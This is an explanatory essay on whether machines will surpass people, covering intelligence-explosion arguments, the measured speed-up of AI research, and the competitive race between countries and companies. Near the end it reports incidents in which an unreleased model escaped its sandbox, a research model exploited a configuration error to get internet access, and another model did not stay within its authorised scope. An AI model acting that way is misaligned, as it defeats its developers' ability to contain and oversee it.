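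Claude worked with Alpöge, who chose the general approach and says Claude far outpaced him towards the end. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes his account of the decisive step, which he credits to Claude. The step is a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, which fill the role of another ingredient in the proof of a simpler, related problem. This division of labour is based on Alpöge's own account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. People may also have been able to solve the problem without AI. Mathematicians are still examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo, a researcher at Stanford, wrote without it.

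A more general objection is that proving a conjecture is different from inventing a theory. Riemann had already stated the problem, mathematicians had agreed for over a century that it mattered, and Claude could use Lean to check each step. Someone inventing a theory may start without a conjecture, as Darwin did when he sailed on the *Beagle*, and has to decide which question to ask and which concepts to use, often with no test of success for years.

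The distinction is less sharp than it looks, because a hard proof can require new theory. Tao said in March that mathematicians prized the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they were "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" or an unexpected connection found. If Claude's chain of theta lifts is such an idea, the proof is some evidence that machines can also create theories. If it is an enormous combination of known techniques, Tao's expectation was wrong and the objection keeps most of its force. Understanding AI reports that the proof is still too long and too rough for anyone to tell.

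Neither answer would show whether the ability extends to other work. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In mathematics and programming, unlike in most fields, a machine can check its own answers quickly and easily, and AI has advanced fastest in these two fields. The proof is therefore strong evidence against a ceiling at the human level in mathematics, but much weaker evidence against one in diplomacy or running a company.

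## The argument from machines that improve machines

In 1965 Good argued that once machines surpass people, they will become far more intelligent than people. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses everyone at all intellectual activities can design a better machine than any person could. That machine can design a better one still. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'," Good wrote, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He rated the arrival of that machine only as more probable than not, but he thought the explosion would certainly follow.

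The argument does not establish how much better each machine will be than the last. Suppose a machine can design a successor 1% better than itself, that successor can design one only 0.5% better, the next 0.25%, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, as Good expected, but no machine in the series is more than about 2% better than the first.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's third premise, that superintelligence will follow soon after machines surpass the most intelligent human, depends on an assumption he calls the proportionality thesis in *The Singularity*. The thesis is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its creator can design something 10% more intelligent than anything its creator could design. The same holds for every later machine.

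The thesis only has to hold until the series reaches superintelligence. If that means 100 times human intelligence, and each generation gains 10%, this takes 49 generations. Chalmers also allows the thesis to apply to only one kind of machine, as long as people can build the first of that kind. The process could even start with a system that is weaker than people overall but good at improving itself.

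Chalmers names three ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit. Returns may diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Finally, more intelligent systems may not be better designers.

Chalmers also concedes that the argument depends on the measure of intelligence. If it works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. Scores of 100, 200, 400 and 800 double at each step, but their logarithms, 2, 2.3, 2.6 and 2.9, rise by 15%, 13% and 12%. He therefore asks for a measure that fits people's intuitive judgements of intelligence. But nobody has a scale on which "10% more intelligent" has a definite meaning, so the thesis is hard to test as he first states it.

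His second version replaces general intelligence with a capacity, G. It assumes that G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with more G. It also assumes that people can build a machine with more G than they have, and that some other capacity people care about, H, rises when G rises far enough. G might be programming ability, and H might be some kind of reasoning. If all three assumptions hold and nothing interferes, G will explode, and so will H.

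This version is better because it separates the abilities that would explode from those that might not. Chalmers finds it more plausible that scientific ability would track G than that the capacity to be happy would. A machine could keep improving as a programmer and remain a mediocre negotiator. The correlations between benchmarks give some support to the idea that other abilities would improve too, but they come from existing models, and an explosion would take G far beyond the range in which anyone has measured them.

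### What the returns decide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, analyses Good's argument in economic terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more capability a system gets by using its existing capability to improve itself.

Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points on some agreed scale, and each later round adds a fixed multiple of the gain before it:

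| Each gain, compared with the last | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 18 | 33.6 | 44.6 | 50 |
| The same | 20 | 50 | 100 | none |
| 1.2 times | 22 | 74.4 | 259.6 | none |

The first two rounds look almost the same in all three cases. By the tenth, the total in the bottom row is nearly six times that in the top row.

The length of each round also matters, because ten rounds that took a century each would not be an explosion. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and machines do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months. Even an infinite series of these doublings would take only four years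 in total. Physical limits would end the series before speed became infinite, but Chalmers doubts that human thought is anywhere near those limits.

Solomonoff's series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, which is unlikely if researchers make the easy discoveries first. But an explosion is still possible if the difficulty increases slowly enough. Suppose that each doubling of capability also doubles the research that machines do in a month. Progress then speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down if it needs more. A doubling that needs 1.5 times as much research, for example, takes only 0.75 times as long. The economic model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* also allows automation to offset diminishing returns, and it adds two sources of feedback. Research in one sector makes research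 in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research.

Machines can pass people without an explosion. The series with shrinking gains takes them past the human level in the fifth round if they start 30 points below it, but never gets them there if they start 60 points below. Exponential growth can also be slow. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest, which takes about 70 years to double and never gives its owner a "wealth explosion". So someone can reject Good's explosion and still expect machines to surpass people at everything. The economics blogger Noah Smith takes roughly this position. He is agnostic about an explosion but expects AI to be strongly superhuman in most or all respects soon.

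### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement, and that this will cause a discontinuity in human history. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow this way.

One objection, from Thorstad, is that accelerating growth that continues until machines far exceed people is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and neither Chalmers nor Bostrom supplies it. This is a fair objection to anyone who calls the intelligence explosion certain, as Good did. It has less force against someone who gives it a 10% chance and wants to prepare for it.

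Another objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. However, density doubled just over 20 times in that period, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. If a doubling of AI capability also doubled the available research labour, that labour could easily grow faster than the amount needed. But AI research may get harder more quickly than chip research did, since the same study found much steeper diminishing returns in the economy as a whole.

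Thorstad's third objection is that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If machines do 90% of a research project instantly and the remaining 10% takes as long as before, the project finishes only ten times faster. The technology site The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A defender of the argument can reply that people will automate the slow step next. That reply works for code review, but less well for a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

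Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models the case in which testing is the slow step. An agent of intelligence β picks a productive hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a share r of the hypotheses are productive. Its chance of a productive pick is

β + (1 − β) × r

If only 1% of the pool is productive, an agent with β = 0.9 makes a productive pick 90.1% of the time and one with β = 0.1 does so 10.9% of the time. Because a test takes both agents equally long, the first is about eight times as fast, and its advantage can never exceed 0.9/0.1 = 9. This ceiling is low only because the weaker agent already knows what to try one time in ten. If its β were 0.001, the ceiling would be 900. Luuk also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields, where tests are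 quick. AI research is partly such a field, since a small experiment may take minutes, but a full-scale training run is closer to laboratory work.

Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits. Transistors can only get so small, and computers need electricity and factories. Chalmers's reply that the limits of physics are far off helps only in part, because growth can slow long before it reaches them if each step costs more than anyone will pay. A stronger reply is that better algorithms let the same chips do more, so intelligence can grow for a while without more hardware.

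Finally, Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power often brings only linear gains in performance. Neil Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. But what counts as linear depends on the scale. A chess program whose rating rises by 400 points every few years is improving linearly in points, yet each 400 points multiply its expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten. Whether the gains are too small depends on how much better they make a machine at AI research, which chess ratings don't measure. The objection does show that exponential growth in hardware does not guarantee exponential growth in ability.

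### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), Chollet objects to treating intelligence as something inside a brain that can be increased on its own. A brain works as part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in the body of an octopus would probably not survive for long on the sea floor. Most of what makes a modern person capable, from language to libraries, is outside the brain, and a gifted child who grew up without it would invent very little.

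He adds that no single person has ever designed a machine more intelligent than themselves. Civilisation as a whole builds AI, through many people over decades. This exposes a gap in Good's argument. A machine that surpasses every individual, including every AI designer, might still be worse at designing AI than a company with thousands of engineers and a century of published science to draw on.

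In a reply the same year, Yudkowsky argued that people and chimpanzees live on the same planet but only people built a civilisation, so differences between brains can matter enormously. Chollet could answer that people took tens of thousands of years to accumulate that civilisation. But a machine does not have to repeat the process, because current models start with much of what people have written and work inside companies that already have the chips and the data. Developers can also run thousands of copies at once, so a machine need not compete alone against a whole company.

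Chollet also argues that self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. Scientists build better instruments, which help them make discoveries and build still better instruments. Yet science, in his view, progresses roughly linearly even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially, because friction grows along with the system. Linear progress is hard to verify because there is no agreed unit of scientific progress. He is right that feedback alone is not enough to cause an explosion, as the series with shrinking gains illustrates. Whether the friction in AI research is strong enough to cancel the feedback still has to be measured.

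### How much AI research machines do

People disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 note for METR, two economists list the competing definitions. Some people count any feedback from a model's abilities to the next model, and by that definition recursive self-improvement has already begun. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human involvement. The note introduces *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors. They avoid using the term in a technical sense and instead ask how strong the feedback is.

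Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, reports that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude still does this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a bias in their judgement would affect the result. The share of work done by machines is also different from the speed of progress, and the company reported no sustained doubling of its overall pace at that point.

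OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

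Scores on tests of research skills can rise quickly without showing much about research as a whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a system must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But a system that can rerun an experiment may still be unable to choose which experiment to run. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that such benchmarks may not reflect automation in practice, and they propose tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. If machines were replacing researchers, that share should rise as companies spend relatively more on computers and less on wages.

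The amount of code a company writes is another tempting measure. In a separate July note, METR (2026) estimates what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic would imply. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding, a standard economic formula puts the increase in what each researcher achieves at

8^0.5 = 2.83,

or almost three times. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. Even these figures may be too high, because AI systems can write long-winded code, and eight times as many lines may not do eight times as much.

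### METR inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence so far comes from METR researchers who investigated Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and they interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company now improves its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers the estimate very uncertain and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

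The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, which would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

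Anthropic's earlier finding of no sustained doubling is compatible with this estimate. METR's data include unreleased models, the latest of which Anthropic finished training in September or October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could also mean that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend, but outsiders cannot test them.

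In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff put the boost to their own productivity at about 12 times. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, finding that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research. But even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it would not contradict the figure of 2, because people who write code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for chips, and some of what they produce may not contribute to the next model.

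METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most useful, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and did so. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defends the decision by saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, so the company's interest in looking fast does not obviously explain METR's result.

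The index itself is a larger worry. It is based on tasks that are easy to check, and AI improves fastest at those. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. As with Epoch AI's original index, equal gains in score may also not represent equal gains in ability. Furthermore, not every acceleration comes from machines doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three out of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models. People invented the method these models use, which is to work through a problem at length before answering.

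If METR's estimate is right and Anthropic stays at twice its old pace, its index will rise along a steeper straight line. An explosion would instead require better models to keep increasing the pace. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that finding and changed its mind several times during the investigation.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

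Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, thinks the feedback is real but much too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger. In the points series, that suggests that each gain produces only 0.1 to 0.2 times as much in the next round, so an initial gain of 10 points would lead to a total of at most 12.5. He argued in September that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each advance adds less speed than the last, that progress needs exponentially more chips and money, and that no acceleration was visible yet.

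METR's report weakens the last of these arguments, at least for one company. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used other evidence, internal data from OpenAI and Google, to argue that AI can handle much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it has not released anything as detailed. The two sides are therefore partly describing different companies with different measures, and both could be correct. Naam grants that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

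The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noah Smith summarises in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at costs. AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

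Automation could change that relationship by making research labour cheap, depending on how well labour can replace chips. A laboratory with enough chips for ten large experiments a year could use 10,000 automated researchers to choose and design those experiments better, but it still couldn't run an eleventh. It would speed up for a while and then level off, unless the researchers found ways to learn the same things from experiments a hundredth of the size. Cunningham and colleagues discuss shortages of data, chips and experiments as reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They know least about how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. They call their estimates very loose and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

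The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers a reason to expect one. Smith reports his view that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous problems within a few years. Patel argues that both fields contain many easy gains for anyone with enough persistence and skill. The comparison holds best for small experiments that a computer can run and score by itself. It is weaker for ideas that work in a small model but fail in a large one, because discovering the failure takes an expensive training run, and no program like Lean can check for it in advance.

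Forecasts based on this evidence vary widely. In September more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on the subject. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations point to the automation of months-long research projects by mid-2028. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that, after METR's report, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz himself sees a somewhat under 50% chance that a system able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027.

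Better measurements would narrow the range, but perhaps not in time. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that almost all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release. Early data look much the same whether growth is about to level off, as in an S-curve, or continue.

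## The argument that competition makes it unstoppable

Chalmers thought one of the most likely obstacles to machines surpassing humans was that people would know how to build such machines and decide not to. According to the argument from competition, nobody will hold back, because doing so would put them at too great a disadvantage. Vinge gave the standard version in 1993. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", because each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

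Vinge was writing about every advance, including modest ones, while recent versions of the argument focus on the final one, superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owners a military advantage comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons. "Winner takes all," writes Hunter Ash, whom *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes, "and there is no pause button." Ash thinks even the nuclear comparison is too mild, because a country that loses this race can't build its own machine in time to retaliate.

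The argument has four premises:

1. The prize is real: whoever first builds machines that outperform people will gain a great advantage over everyone else.
2. The rivals believe this.
3. Nobody can verify that a rival has stopped.
4. Nobody can deter a rival from breaking an agreement.

The second premise has more influence than the first on whether countries race, because governments act on what they believe, and believing in a race can help to start one. But even if all four premises hold, they show only that research will continue. A defender also has to assume conditional inevitability, the claim that research will succeed if it continues. Competition is supposed to make the inevitability unconditional by ruling out a decision to stop.

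### One disputed number

Suppose that two countries, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a country certain that its rival would hold back would still do better by racing.

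The payoff of 4 might instead be 2, because a country that races alone still beats its rival but may lose control of what it builds and suffer along with everyone else. A then prefers restraint if B restrains, since it gets 3 instead of 2, but still prefers to race if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. If A thinks that B will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 3p to A, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better if p is above one half.

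Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a game of this second kind, a trust dilemma. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence could defeat any army, but argue that a machine that powerful would also threaten the country that built it. A rival might attack the project before it was finished, and the few people in charge of the machine could overthrow their own government. In their example, each side gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, restraint is the better choice when p is above one in nine.

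Leaders may still build a superintelligence they consider dangerous. In another of their examples, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, which would threaten human survival, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, they will build it. To change their minds, someone would have to persuade them that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%.

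*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would hold back from racing. Each state either pauses or races, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1 and, if victory is decisive, a safe defeat is worth 0. In one version with equally capable states, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. Their formulas then imply that neither state will break a mutual pause if it thinks the harm from a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. But a state will pause while its rival races only if it thinks the harm would be more than about 8.9 times that value. Between these thresholds, the states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does.

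Extinction would surely be more than 1.6 times as bad as a victory would be good, so the model seems to support a pause. But the result depends heavily on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of experts who disagree widely. If racing gave the same advantage with a 1% risk, the figure would rise from 1.6 to about 38. Two governments with identical values could therefore choose differently because one trusted its engineers more. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

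*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It defines a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so slowing down while the rival continues always makes a country less secure. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe, so it could hardly support a pause. The defence of this omission is that domination by a rival is an immediate threat, while losing control of AI is a future one. Governments may think this way, but that doesn't show they are right to.

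In two studies from the research organisation RAND, the outcome also depends on how the dangers compare with the rewards. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs of AGI exceed the advantage of being first. Its main model assumes that one country will develop AGI, so it examines how recklessly countries race and can't show that AGI is inevitable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of AGI.

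Restraint can be stable even if 4 is the right value for racing while the other side restrains, provided the countries play repeatedly. Suppose each side restrains until the other races, and then races for ever. Cheating gains 1 in the first round (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3), so restraint is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. Each side must also be able to see when the other cheats, and a single victory must not end the game. In Ash's version of the argument, there will be no other round. The solution fits Vinge's version better, because there the advantage comes from many small advances.

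More rivals make restraint harder. If five developers each have an independent 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all five keep it is 59%.

### Checking and punishing

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification doesn't have to be perfect, because in a trust dilemma a country wants to cheat only if it thinks its rival is likely to cheat. Training the most capable models requires huge data centres, which satellites can detect. Auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices in the chips could provide further checks.

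The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal other military secrets. Inspection is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and the civilian economy doesn't depend on it. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions.

This is doubtful because the companies closest to superintelligence are trying to reach it by improving the products they already sell. A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to train a successor. Better algorithms could also make cheating easier by reducing the number of chips needed. If a training run needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement falls by two thirds each year, the same run will need only about 1,200 in four years. Inspectors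 might be able to detect large projects for several years and then lose that ability.

Countries could deter a defector in several ways. In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed that countries in a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any rival project that came close to dominance, and that this threat could deter everyone. A milder penalty is to cut off the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a few governments have considerable control over who gets them.

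The fourth premise is therefore too strong. Threats could still fail against a project that was hidden or further along than outsiders believed. An airstrike on a nuclear power could also start the war the agreement was meant to prevent.

### Three technologies that people held back

In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of people. Researchers in Shanghai announced in 2018 that they had cloned two macaques, but nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a human being. There is little incentive to break the bans, because few people want a clone, most attempts would probably end in miscarriage or early death, and no country would gain power from a success. This is true even though cloning a person would cost far less than training a leading AI model, and a private clinic would be much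 easier to conceal than a data centre. The first premise therefore fails for human cloning, which makes it weak evidence about a technology that promises wealth and military power.

Biological weapons are a harder test. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and was partly hidden behind a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, but President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former second-in-command, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their old sites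 in 1991.

This supports the third premise. Biological weapons are cheap, and the equipment in a weapons plant can look like the equipment in a vaccine factory. But the Americans did not restart their programme despite their suspicions. They already had nuclear weapons, and germs are hard to control on a battlefield. They therefore lost much less by holding back alone than the 0 in the game suggests. A large AI project would be harder to hide because of its chips and electricity, but a government that believed AI would give it a decisive advantage would find it much harder to hold back alone. Unlike biological weapons, AI also earns money from ordinary customers.

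Nuclear testing is a case in which rivals held back for a time. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, the United States followed within weeks, and in October the Soviets exploded the largest bomb ever built. In 1963 the same three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and they have not tested in any of those places since. They left out underground tests because some were hard to tell from earthquakes and the countries could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The Americans wanted at least seven a year and the Soviets offered three.

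Like frontier AI, nuclear testing was expensive, and the rivals believed that their security depended on it. Tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive dust that other countries could detect. Training runs are more like underground tests, because outsiders may know that something is happening without knowing exactly what. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty also let its signatories keep improving their weapons through underground tests, so it demanded little of them. France and China refused to sign it and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

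These cases show that countries sometimes hold back a technology with military uses, but not that they will give up one they expect to be decisive. None of the three technologies had a large commercial market, whereas AI offers both military power and profit. A long halt would therefore require governments to fear AI much more than they feared most of the technologies they gave up.

### The companies in 2026

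In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, a change the newsletter Transformer reported under the title *The end of voluntary pauses*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had presented itself as unusually cautious, so this is good evidence that competition weakens such promises.

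In August, however, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the decision. The company held back training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and somewhat longer on its largest planned run. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. This second pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also covers its end.

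OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in September. Shelving a finished model can lose a company sales, but it doesn't necessarily slow research, because employees may still be able to use the model internally.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. In the announcement, reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he attributed the delay to higher standards and not to an incident. He called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month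 lead would give up half of it in six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller experiments continue and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and related work.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see training begin. The company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But Anthropic released new models while it waited. Its share price rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy the shares that day for other reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

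These pauses refute the claim that competition prevents any company from stopping at all. OpenAI stopped twice without a promise from its rivals to do the same, and says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pauses are much weaker evidence that anyone can stop for long. Each was short enough that a company with a plausible lead could stay ahead, and each company stopped to improve its safeguards and then continue. Even a company that paused for six weeks every year would need only a little over eleven years to do ten years' work.

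Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a longer halt. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also argues that competition can improve safety. When recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he says, those companies become more interested in adopting it. Employees of leading AI companies have also written an open letter on pacing the frontier, which suggests that some of them care about more than speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to set an example also gives its rivals a reason to race.

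Hours after Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a proposal to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also say that they often make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, which is an example of the third premise among companies in a single country.

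OpenAI's proposed limits use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI names nobody to verify the limits and sets no penalty for exceeding them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay under the limit and still build a more capable system. Amodei instead wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

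Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that national laws would buy too little time, because making the risk very small requires a slowdown of many years and the American lead over China is much shorter. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thus accepts that competition limits what one country can do alone, but not that it makes an agreement impossible.

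### The public and the governments

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. A poll by the institute found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

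Roussel and colleagues say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports this result. But that poll, from 2023, found that 61% of respondents thought AI threatened humanity's future, and someone can think that and still oppose a ban. A person can also support a worldwide ban but want their own country to race if others refuse to join. The polls therefore weaken the idea that the public wants to race, but they don't show that voters would accept falling behind.

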